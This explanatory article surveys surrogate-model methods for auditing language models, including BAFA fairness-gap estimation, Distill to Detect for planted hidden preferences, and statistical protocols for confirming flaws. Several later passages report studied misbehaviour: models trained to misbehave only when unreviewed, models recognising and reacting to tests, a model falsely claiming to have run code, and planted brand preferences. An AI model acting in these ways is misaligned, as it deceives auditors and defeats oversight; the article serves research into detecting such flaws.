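A small surrogate can't copy all of a language model's behaviour, because the model accepts any text and can answer with any text. Most audits therefore use a surrogate to copy only the model's answers to one narrow question, such as how a patient's race changes a medical estimate. Two methods from 2026 use surrogates differently. BAFA uses pairs of surrogates to measure a fairness gap with few queries, and Distill to Detect uses a deliberately limited surrogate to expose a hidden preference.

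### Copying one task

Readable surrogates work on language models if the auditor asks them for a number. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* describes one such audit of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. The researchers invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, blood test results and races (Black or white). They asked each model to estimate how well each patient's kidneys filter blood, then fitted the answers with the formula doctors use, in which each property of the patient multiplies the estimate by some factor.

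A 2009 version of the medical formula included a factor for Black patients, which medical experts have since rejected. The surrogates showed that two of the three language models still applied such a factor.

| | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier, so this error could delay treatment. Race was assigned at random to the invented patients, so these factors can't be side effects of another recorded feature, as they could be in the COMPAS audits. But an auditor who already suspected that race affected the estimate could have found the same flaw with far fewer queries by changing only the race in matched prompts.

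The regression was more useful for heart disease, where it covered 20 risk factors at once. It showed that Gemini's estimates fell slightly as uric acid rose, although higher uric acid is associated with more heart disease. But a regression can show only the effects the auditor includes. It also smooths out some of the original model's behaviour. The language models' kidney estimates clustered around certain values while the surrogates' did not, so the surrogates could miss errors caused by rounding near a treatment threshold.

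Researchers have also applied readable surrogates to *judges*, language models that grade other models' answers. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) explains individual decisions about harmful content with concepts that count for and against each decision, then merges these explanations into a short set of rules. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) works less directly, by training a readable classifier to recognise judgments made by language models. The classifier's weights point to biases towards length and style. An auditor could use similar methods on a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training, because its output is already a number.

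Auditors who use a judge model to decide whether the original model's answers are flawed should check how the judge was trained, because a judge trained on the original's outputs may have the same flaw and so miss it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between language models may come from distillation rather than independent reasoning.

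### Active fairness auditing

Suppose an auditor wants to measure the gap between a lending model's approval rates for men and women. The simplest method is to query the model on random applicants from each group. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) points out that the number of queries this takes grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. Cutting the error from 0.05 to 0.02 takes about six times as many queries.

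Yan and Zhang reduce the number of queries by using what the auditor knows about the type of model. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender uses a linear model. The linear models that fit all the lender's answers so far make up the *version space*. The auditor finds the largest and smallest approval gaps among these models. If the two gaps differ by no more than 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true gap. Otherwise, the auditor queries another applicant to rule out more models.

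A narrow range also protects against a lender that changes its model after the audit. Suppose there are 200 possible female applicants, and the auditor queries a random 100 and gets a good estimate of the approval rate for all 200. The lender could then switch to a model that keeps the same decisions for those 100 women but changes them for the other 100, which could move the women's approval rate by as much as 50 percentage points. If every model in the version space has nearly the same gap, the lender can't change the gap much without contradicting an answer it gave during the audit or using a different type of model.

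Yan and Zhang's method works only if the company's type of model is limited in which sets of answers it can fit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the models could fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. An auditor then can't use the answer for one applicant to predict the answer for another. Large neural networks come close to being able to fit any set of answers. Yan and Zhang's experiments used only linear models and small datasets.

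### BAFA

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to language models. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), measures whether a model ranks texts less accurately for one group than for another. For a system that scores comments for toxicity, a group's AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment about the group gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The fairness gap is one group's AUC minus the other's.

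The auditor needs a pool of texts for which the group and the right answer are already known. BAFA then works as follows:

1. Query the original on a few texts, covering each combination of group and right answer.
2. Train two surrogates to match every score received so far to within 0.01. Push one towards the largest possible fairness gap and the other towards the smallest.
3. Use the midpoint of the two gaps as the estimate. Stop if half the distance between them is within the acceptable error.
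4. Otherwise, compare the two surrogates' scores on all the remaining texts, query the original on the 16 where they differ most, and go back to step 2.

The surrogates are versions of BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018. BAFA also gives extra weight to combinations of group and answer that it has queried too rarely.

#### A small example

Suppose the auditor has found that the AUC for group A is 1 and has queried the first two of group B's four comments.

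| Comment | Toxic? | Original's score | Surrogate with smallest gap | Surrogate with largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Yes | Unknown | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | No | Unknown | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The comments form four pairs, each with one toxic and one harmless comment. The first surrogate ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC for group B is 1 and its gap is 0. The second ranks comment 3 below both harmless comments, so its AUC is 0.5 and its gap is 0.5. The auditor's estimate is 0.25, which could be 0.25 too high or too low.

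The surrogates differ by 0.5 on comment 3 and by 0.2 on comment 4, so the auditor queries comment 3. If the original model scores it 0.35, comment 3 ranks above comment 2, and only its order relative to comment 4 is unknown. The gap must then be between 0 and 0.25. If the auditor had queried comment 4 instead and got a score of 0.25, the gap could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

#### Results

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two original models. The first was a toxicity classifier for CivilComments, a set of comments from news sites. They deliberately biased it by training it on wrong labels, which produced a gap of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies in the Bias-in-Bios dataset. Its gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to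 fall below 0.02.

| Method | CivilComments | Bias-in-Bios |
|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |
| Two surrogates, without choosing queries by disagreement | 457 | 512 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |

Stratified sampling picks texts at random while keeping the groups in proportion, and calculates the gap directly from the original model's scores. On CivilComments, using surrogates to estimate the gap reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of 13, and choosing queries by disagreement reduced it by another factor of three. The reduction was smaller for GPT-4.1-mini, where BAFA was also less accurate than stratified sampling for about the first 100 queries.

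In the GPT-4.1-mini test, an error of 0.02 is about as large as the smallest gaps, so the result is less useful than it looks. The paper also reports results for a target error of 0.05, which an auditor could have met on Bias-in-Bios without any queries by reporting a gap of zero.

These counts also depend on the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know. The auditor would have to use the range between the two surrogates to decide when to stop. That range contained the true gap 95% of the time on CivilComments but only 33% of the time on Bias-in-Bios. The misses were usually small, about 0.01 on average, but even that is a large error when the whole gap may be 0.02.

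#### Why the range depends on the surrogates

BAFA's range covers only gaps that its surrogates can produce. Suppose the surrogates in the example could never give comment 3 a score below 0.5, perhaps because it contains a swear word. Both would then rank every pair correctly, and the auditor would report a gap of zero with complete confidence. But if the original scored comment 3 at 0.2 and comment 4 at 0.4, the true gap would be 0.5.

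A more flexible type of surrogate reduces this risk but widens the range. If the surrogates could give the remaining comments any score, each query would settle only one comment's score, as in Godinot and colleagues' proof. BERT is very flexible in principle, but the range probably narrows quickly in practice because training finds only some of the surrogates that fit the answers. Training may therefore miss the true largest and smallest gaps.

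This also helps explain why the range was more reliable on CivilComments. The toxicity classifier was itself a version of BERT, while GPT-4.1-mini has a different design and is probably much larger. Hartmann and colleagues say that auditors shouldn't treat the range as a guarantee when the two designs differ. They got similar results with two other surrogates, but both were closely related to BERT, so the results don't show what would happen with a very different surrogate.

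#### Why not train one faithful surrogate?

An auditor could instead train a single surrogate and measure its gap. Hartmann and colleagues tried this with the toxicity classifier and needed roughly 500 to 750 queries before the surrogate's gap matched the original's. With fewer queries, the surrogate's gap was often in the right direction but the wrong size. Its scores were close to the original's on average, but the gap depends on the order of scores within each group, and small errors can change that order.

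BAFA's surrogates only have to identify the texts where another answer would help most, and they can do that while still being poor copies. This is why BAFA got within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries, long before a single surrogate was reliable.

The method needs more computing. Each full audit took about four to six hours on one graphics processor, mostly to retrain the two surrogates. Saving a few thousand queries is worth the extra computing when a provider limits queries or charges a lot for them, but stratified sampling might cost less when queries are cheap and unlimited.

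### Distill to Detect

An auditor using BAFA has to decide which gap to measure. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) look for preferences the auditor hasn't thought of. Suppose a company pays a supplier to fine-tune an open language model for customer service, and the supplier secretly trains it to favour one brand. If the preference appears only when a customer asks about the kind of product that brand sells, general testing will probably miss it.

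The company has both the suspect model and the public base model it came from. To make a surrogate, it adds a small component called a *cartridge* to the base model and trains only the cartridge to match the suspect's probabilities on ordinary requests. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token that influence everything it writes afterwards. A cartridge is a set of such numbers that come from training instead of from a real prompt. It works like a hidden prompt that doesn't have to correspond to any words.

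The company then searches the surrogate for unusual preferences. A cartridge is too small to copy everything that fine-tuning changed, and Talaei and colleagues rely on this limit to make the hidden preference easier to see.

#### The theory

Suppose the supplier's training raises the log-probability of "Fanta" by 0.5 on unrelated requests. Other effects of the same training lower it by 0.4, masking most of the preference, so the suspect model's log-probability is only 0.1 higher than its base's. If a surrogate learns the whole preference but only 0.1 of the masking, its shift is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, four times the suspect's.

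The paper's main theorem expresses this as a ratio between the surrogate's shift towards the preferred answer and the suspect's:

ratio = 1 − (the part of the other changes that the surrogate misses) / (the suspect's shift)

In the example, the ratio is 1 − (−0.3)/0.1 = 4. It depends on the surrogate's size, as the table shows with invented numbers.

| Surrogate | Preference learned | Masking learned | Total shift |
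|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Medium | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Large enough to copy everything | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

A small surrogate should learn the preference first if the preference changes the probabilities in a similar way on many prompts, because learning that one pattern reduces the training loss on all of them. If the masking consists of many small changes that differ between prompts, learning each change uses some of the surrogate's limited capacity and helps on only a few prompts. This is the simplicity bias described earlier, but here it helps the auditor. The theorem assumes that preferences and masking have this structure, so experiments are needed to test whether they do in real models.

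#### The experiments

Talaei and colleagues used subliminal learning to plant a preference for owls in one copy of Llama-3.2-3B and for Fanta in another, using lists of numbers and a prompt that named the favourite. They stopped training when each copy often named its favourite if asked directly but almost never mentioned it otherwise. They then trained the surrogates on 5,000 general requests.

They searched for the preferences with Petri, an automated auditing agent that questions a model and reports what it finds. They ran it 30 times on each suspect model and each surrogate. For comparison, they also trained some surrogates with LoRA and others by updating all the weights. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often Petri named the planted preference.

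| Model that Petri examined | Llama, owls | Llama, Fanta | Qwen3, owls | Qwen3, Fanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| Cartridge surrogate | 70% | 100% | 40% | 47% |
| LoRA surrogate | 10% | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| Full-model surrogate | 17% | 47% | 23% | 3% |

The cartridge made the preference easier to find in all four cases, while the other surrogates made it harder to find about as often as they made it easier. The figures are uncertain with only 30 sessions, and the 95% interval for the 70% result runs from 51% to 85%. A second auditing agent found the preferences less often but showed the same pattern on Llama. It named owls in 13% of sessions with the suspect and 30% with the cartridge, and Fanta in 17% with the suspect and 67% with the cartridge.

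The agent came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours for testing audit methods.

The LoRA and full-model surrogates had learned the Fanta preference too. When asked directly about soft drinks, they named Fanta 70% and 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the cartridge surrogate. Talaei and colleagues think these two surrogates had also learned to hide the preference on other topics, as the suspect model did.

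The cartridge also worked after a further stage of training. The researchers trained an owl-loving model on maths problems, which raised its maths score from 68.5% to 78.5% and barely changed its preference for owls. Petri then found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions (93%) with the cartridge, but in about 27% of sessions with the other surrogates.

#### Does the theory explain the results?

The theory predicts that a medium-sized surrogate works best. Talaei and colleagues tried cartridges of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and the planted favourite appeared in the surrogate's answers most often at 16 tokens. They suggest that an auditor try all five sizes and use the one with the strongest result. The auditor would need to do the same with a clean model for comparison, because picking the strongest of five results makes a false alarm more likely.

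Other evidence fits the theory less well. If a small size were enough, a very small LoRA surrogate should also expose the preference. But across nine LoRA sizes, including the smallest possible, Petri found the Fanta preference in only 33% to 47% of sessions. Talaei and colleagues therefore give a second explanation, that a cartridge has the same form as the prompt that created the preference. In principle, a long enough cartridge could reproduce that prompt's effect exactly.

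The eight strongest patterns of change in the suspect model contained 86% of the shift towards owls but only 51% of the total change. This supports the assumption that the preference is concentrated in a few patterns. But the theorem's ratio is 0.86 here, and only a ratio above 1 would mean that dropping the other patterns made the preference stronger. So this measurement doesn't show that the cartridge works by removing the masking.

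The suspect models had also stopped training early, so they may have learned only part of the original prompt's effect. A cartridge that recovered more of that effect would show a stronger preference than the suspect does, even without masking. The experiments don't rule this out, and if it's true, the method might work poorly on preferences that didn't come from a prompt.

#### Limits

Each planted preference was for a single animal or brand, and all came from prompts. The cartridge also exposed preferences from prompts that described an owl or Fanta without naming it, so the exact wording wasn't essential. But Talaei and colleagues expect the method to be weaker for flaws that spread across many patterns, possibly including political slant and demographic stereotypes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a behaviour was planted strongly affects how easy it is to find. Models taught a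 behaviour through invented documents were easier to audit than models taught through demonstrations.

The auditing agents also had help, because Petri's instructions said that the model had a planted preference, and one version listed categories to try, including animals, drinks and brands. Even so, Petri sometimes reported preferences that weren't there, including one for nuclear energy in about a quarter of sessions. Talaei and colleagues didn't put a clean fine-tuned model through the same process, so we don't know how often a cartridge would produce a convincing false alarm.

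Once a surrogate reveals a possible preference, an auditor can easily check it by asking the suspect model directly. In one test, the suspect model named owls in 94% of its answers to direct questions about animals, although Petri found this preference in only 20% of sessions.

#### When a worse copy is more useful

The full-model surrogate had far more capacity than the cartridge to imitate the original model, but it revealed less. A hidden preference would be just as hard to find in a perfect copy as in the original. BAFA also works without a faithful copy.

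But incomplete copying can also lose a flaw, as it did with the lists that stopped early. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect should therefore train surrogates of several sizes and keep the small ones despite their lower fidelity.

### Access in late 2026

These methods need different things from the original's owner.

| Method | Outputs needed | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on invented cases | A number written in the answer | Nothing else |
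| BAFA | A score for each text | Right answers and group labels |
| Distill to Detect | Probabilities for many possible next tokens | The base model |

#### Hidden probabilities

Distill to Detect cannot currently audit models from the many providers that return only text. Talaei and colleagues trained on the 50 most likely tokens at each position, and they say that adapting the method to text alone is an open problem. For now, the method is better suited to a company checking a model it has bought than to an outside auditor of a closed system.

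BAFA can work without the original model's internal probabilities if the model outputs a score when prompted. Hartmann and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each of 28 occupations from 0 to 100. Such ratings may differ from the model's internal probabilities, so an auditor should use them only if the deployed system also uses them, or after checking that they predict the model's actual decisions.

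#### Rules against copying

Providers also have reasons to stop people from training on their outputs. Chen and Du (2026) note in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* that Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) mention claims in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that some AI companies distil competitors' models in breach of their terms of service. An auditor who trains a surrogate may break the same terms, and the provider could mistake the auditor's queries for an attempt to steal the model.

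Audit researchers have begun to account for the risk that an audit could help someone copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) measures an audit's burden by the number of individual predictions it exposes, because each one could add to that risk. BAFA needs few queries, so a provider would accept it more readily, whereas training a faithful surrogate of a whole language model would expose far more predictions.

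#### Detecting a surrogate

Chen and Du developed a test for whether one model learned from another. They trained 50 models on an original model's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the original's reasoning. Scores on any single question didn't reliably separate the two groups, but total scores over 500 questions separated them perfectly. The test still worked, though less clearly, when they trained the copies on paraphrases of the reasoning.

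An auditor could use the same test to check whether a surrogate has learned anything specific to the original. But Chen and Du's second group trained on reference answers rather than another model's reasoning, so some of the difference may come from learning to write out reasoning at all. The auditor would need a stricter control trained on reasoning from a different original, like the second surrogate in Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

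Xu and colleagues instead mark the outputs. At each step, a secret key divides the possible tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the original slightly favours green ones. A surrogate trained on the text picks up some of this habit. To test a suspected copy, the owner measures the average probability g that it gives to green tokens after n different pieces of text. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary and g is above γ, the probability of a result at least this high from a model that never saw the marked text is at most

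p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ = 0.5, g = 0.55 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.007. Earlier marking methods favoured all green tokens equally, but Xu and colleagues favour those to which a stand-in for the surrogate already assigns high probability, since these are easier for a surrogate to learn. On school maths problems, their method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 with no extra loss of accuracy.

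The mark is a small flaw that the surrogate inherits if the original's probabilities include it, and that only the surrogate has if they don't. Either way, it probably won't matter much to an auditor. *Antidistillation sampling*, a related method from 2025, is a bigger problem because it changes the original's outputs so that models trained on them perform worse. An auditor may not be able to tell whether a provider uses it, so a poor surrogate could mean that the original is hard to copy, that the auditor trained the surrogate badly, or that the provider has interfered.

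The best solution is an agreement with the provider. The provider could supply probabilities, turn off defences against copying for the auditor's account, and permit the auditor to train surrogates. The auditor should then compare some answers from that account with answers from an ordinary one, to check that both accounts use the same model.

#### Is access to the weights better?

Direct access to the original model's internals can show things that a surrogate can't. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed how strongly concepts such as gender were active inside language models while the models made simulated high-stakes decisions. The decisions depended substantially on these protected attributes, even where ordinary input-output tests had found little or no bias. A surrogate trained on the answers from those tests would have had little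 or no bias to learn.

But access to weights doesn't always help much. When Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small neural networks that predict outcomes for stroke patients, its surrogate formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. Those networks had only 25 inputs, which an auditor can vary freely. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so access to its internals is likely to matter more.

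## How is a suspected flaw confirmed in the original?

Searching a surrogate gives the auditor a list of suspected flaws, and only the original's outputs can show which are real. The auditor needs a test that could show a suspicion is wrong. A few striking examples aren't enough, because a long search will usually turn up some applicant whom the lender treats oddly.

### The protocol

1. State the flaw as a prediction with a direction, such as "the lender refuses freelancers from college B more often than freelancers from college A".
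2. Before querying the original, fix the number of tests, the smallest difference that would matter and the strength of evidence required.
3. Write fresh applications in matched pairs. The two applications in a pair differ only in the college.
4. Send both to the original, in random order.
5. Compare the results with the limits from step 2, and report them whether or not they confirm the flaw.

The applications must be ones that weren't in the distillation data, because the surrogate learned from the original's answers to that data, including any accidental patterns in them. Testing the original on the same data could reproduce an accidental pattern and make it look like a confirmed flaw.

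The prediction has to name the colleges because some college always does worst. *PowerBench* (2026), which compares how often 22 language models refuse the same requests in eight languages, notes that chance alone produces a positive gap between a model's most and least refused languages. If a lender refuses 30% of applicants from each of eight colleges and an auditor sends 200 separate applications from each, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates in the audit would average about 9 percentage points.

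### A worked example

Suppose the auditor sends 200 matched pairs and gets these decisions.

| | Refused with college B | Approved with college B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with college A | 40 | 105 |
| Refused with college A | 40 | 15 |

The college changed the decision in 55 pairs, 40 of them in the predicted direction. If the college had no effect, each of the 55 would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

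χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625/55 ≈ 11.4

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the college made no difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare the answers of 17 models in Chinese and English.

The other 145 pairs don't indicate a direction, so the test ignores them, but they affect the size of the flaw. The refusal rate is 27.5% with college A and 40% with college B, a difference of 12.5 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 20. If the auditor had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter, this result would just pass. With a threshold of 10 points, it would show that the college has an effect, but not that the effect is large enough to matter.

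The result is evidence about the lender even if the surrogate is a poor copy. The auditor needs a reference model only if they want to claim that the surrogate inherited the flaw.

Some flaws have no natural matched pair. If a language model invents citations, the auditor can compare how often it does so with a fixed limit and with another model's rate. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, registered two criteria of this kind before testing 13 models with planted behaviours from AuditBench. Each model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to exceed the rate of the model it came from by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of a 95% interval. Seven of the 13 models met both criteria.

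#### Testing many suspicions

If the auditor tests 50 suspected flaws that are all false, a 5% threshold will pass 2.5 of them on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. The college result still passes, with a p-value of 0.0008.

It passes narrowly, but a different version of the test can change the result. The formula above is an approximation, whereas *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, calculates the exact p-value by treating each changed pair as a fair coin toss. For a 40–15 split, the exact p-value is 0.00102 if the auditor counts uneven splits in both directions, which just misses the threshold. It is 0.0005, which passes, if the auditor counts only the predicted direction. Counting just the predicted direction is legitimate only if the auditor chose to do so before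 seeing the results.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove many apparent findings. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) had four language models answer exam questions in 18 subjects while playing people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant types. Of 720 McNemar tests, five were significant before correction. Two remained significant after a correction that counted only the comparisons within each type of persona, not all 720.

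An auditor should count every suspicion tested on the original, including those that failed. Searches on the surrogate needn't be included, however many inputs they cover, because the test uses fresh answers from the original. This is a statistical advantage of using a surrogate, because searching the original for the most suspicious of a million patterns and then testing that pattern on the same answers would require a far stricter threshold.

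### Originals that give random answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some changes within pairs have nothing to do with the college. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running 16 invented patient cases through a medical agent ten times without changing anything. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

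It might seem natural to subtract this background rate from the share of pairs that changed. But that share is a poor measure of bias. If the original refuses an applicant with probability p_A for college A and p_B for college B, then

expected share of changed pairs = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) + (p_B − p_A)²

The first two terms add up to the average background rate for the two colleges, and the effect of the college adds only its square. If the probabilities of refusal are 0.3 and 0.4, the background rate is 45% and the share of changed pairs is 46%. An auditor who compared those two rates would see a difference of only one point, although college B raises the chance of refusal by ten points.

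McNemar's test does better because it uses the direction of each change. Here 28% of pairs would change against college B and 18% in its favour. With 200 pairs, the expected split of 56 to 36 gives a p-value of about 0.04, which does not meet the corrected threshold. With 1,000 pairs, the expected split of 280 to 180 meets that threshold easily.

One answer per application is enough to test for an overall effect if the pairs are independent. Identifying which applicants the college affects requires repeated queries for each application. A test of direction can also miss effects that cancel out, for example when the college hurts nurses and helps engineers. Biases can similarly cancel when *PowerBench* averages over models, so it reports an unsigned measure of bias alongside the signed one.

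Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely token, doesn't always remove the randomness. It removed it for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a hosted model's repeated answers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Testing at temperature 0 can also mislead an auditor if the deployed system uses a higher temperature. A college that raises the chance of refusal from 49% to 51% would change every decision at temperature 0 but hardly any in practice. The auditor should therefore test the original at the settings its customers get.

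### Pairs that differ in more than one way

Changing the college can also make the application longer or describe an impossible person, such as a graduate of a college that closed before the applicant was born. The original model may then be responding to one of these side effects rather than to the college itself. In the tests of DeepSeek R1 described earlier, human checkers rejected about half of the apparent errors, mostly because the edit had changed the question.

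In their pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues described the same four patients in different ways and recorded six decisions for each. Repeating the same description changed 5 of the 24 decisions, so the 6 changed by the descriptions with the largest effect were weak evidence of bias. They then discovered that they had reworded one baseline prompt after the model declined the first version, so two of the six decisions weren't comparable.

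Their test design includes three controls that an auditor could copy: repeating the input exactly, changing an irrelevant attribute, and inserting a rare word. For the lender, the irrelevant attribute might be the applicant's preferred contact time. If changing that moves as many decisions in one direction as changing the college does, the test hasn't isolated the college's effect.

Comparing two inputs that differ in only one detail can also miss a flaw. Bellibatlu and colleagues state the patient's race in a fixed line of text, but real records also reveal it through names, postcodes and writing style. A model might ignore the stated label and react to those cues. If changing the label has no effect, the auditor can conclude only that the model doesn't react to the label.

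### Originals that change during the audit

The original model may change between training the surrogate and testing the suspected flaws, which can be weeks apart. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a deployed language model can change, including fine-tuning, quantization, distillation and a new system prompt. If the provider fixes a flaw before the test, the test won't find it, even though the surrogate was accurate about the earlier model.

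Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for undisclosed changes in 189 language model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages from two periods:

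S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

The basic test checks whether S is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the answers between the two periods many times and recalculating S each time. For the live services, Chauvin and colleagues instead flagged a change when S was high both in absolute terms and compared with the service's own history.

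They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The average rate was 0.86 per service per year, ranging from zero at some providers, including OpenAI, to 2.2 at Fireworks. At the average rate, there would be about a 19% chance of a change during a three-month audit. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

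The check costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but it requires log-probabilities. Only 23% of the services reachable through the OpenRouter marketplace supplied them. The check also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Without log-probabilities, an auditor can run the same ordinary inputs at the start and end of the audit and compare the answers.

The order of the queries also matters. If the auditor sends all the college A applications in March and all the college B ones in April, a change in the model between the two batches could look like bias. The auditor can prevent this by sending the two applications in each pair close together, in random order.

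A provider might also serve different models to different people. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers can save money by serving smaller or quantized versions of a model, and that a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send them to the full model. Test inputs should therefore look like the provider's normal traffic, unlike the letter "x".

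### Flaws that disappear under test

Even an unchanged model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. The ROC AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Models can therefore recognise tests when asked, but these results don't show how often they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

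Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested sometimes affects models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered this awareness inside models. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model's output expressed suspicion of a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

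Matched pairs only partly protect against distorted results when the lender's model detects a test. If detecting a test makes the model stricter with everyone, the comparison between colleges may still be valid. If it makes the model treat colleges equally, the pairs won't show the flaw. And if only the college B applications look artificial, the model's reaction to them could itself create a difference. To check for this, an auditor can mix the test applications with real ones, ask a language model to pick out the tests, and rewrite those that stand out.

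A test can also miss a flaw because it leaves out the trigger. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. They also trained five similar models without the flaw, then tried ten standard ways of exposing hidden behaviour, with 100 answers per model for each method. None of the methods distinguished the flawed models from the clean ones. If a suspected flaw appears in the surrogate only with a certain system prompt, the auditor should try that prompt on the original before ruling the flaw out.

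Their own method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small part of its trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily. The measure is

R = (rate after updating some of the weights) / (rate after updating all of them)

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely says it has run code, R was 0.64 for that behaviour when Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the weights. R was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it requires permission to fine-tune the original. A high R is a reason to keep looking for a trigger, but it doesn't prove that customers ever see the flaw.

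### Precision and recall

Testing a list of suspicions also shows how good the surrogate is as a screening tool. Two numbers describe this:

precision = (suspected flaws that the original has) / (all suspected flaws)

recall = (the original's flaws that the surrogate reveals) / (all the original's flaws)

The auditor can use the confirmation tests to estimate precision, the share of suspected flaws that are real. If the tests confirm 12 of 50 suspected flaws, the estimate is 24%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 37%. This estimate applies to the whole list of suspected flaws only if the auditor chose the 50 at random from it. The estimate will be too low if the tests were too small to detect some real flaws.

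Recall is harder to measure because it depends on flaws the auditor hasn't found, and testing only the flaws suggested by the surrogate can't reveal the ones it missed. The auditor can look for those by testing the original directly on random inputs. Suppose the auditor sends a lender 1,000 random pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's college, and the lender always gives the same answer to the same application. If the college changes the lender's decision in 30 pairs, and the surrogate's decision also changes in 18 of those, the surrogate's recall for this kind of error is about 60%. This doesn't work for rare flaws, because a flaw that affects 1 applicant in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 random applicants.

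The other solution is to plant flaws in models similar to the original, train surrogates of those models, and count how many of the flaws the search finds. Hartmann and colleagues used a planted bias to check their estimates of a fairness gap, and Talaei and colleagues report this kind of recall for hidden preferences. In the stroke audit, GPT-6 Astra's lists had 96% recall for planted flaws but only about 40% precision.

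Recall for one kind of flaw may be a poor guide to recall for another. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often an auditing agent could name the behaviour planted in a model by questioning the model directly, without a surrogate. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. When the agent was given summaries of conversations from Petri, its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 on models with strong views about animal welfare. The agent could make ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right, so these figures don't measure precision.

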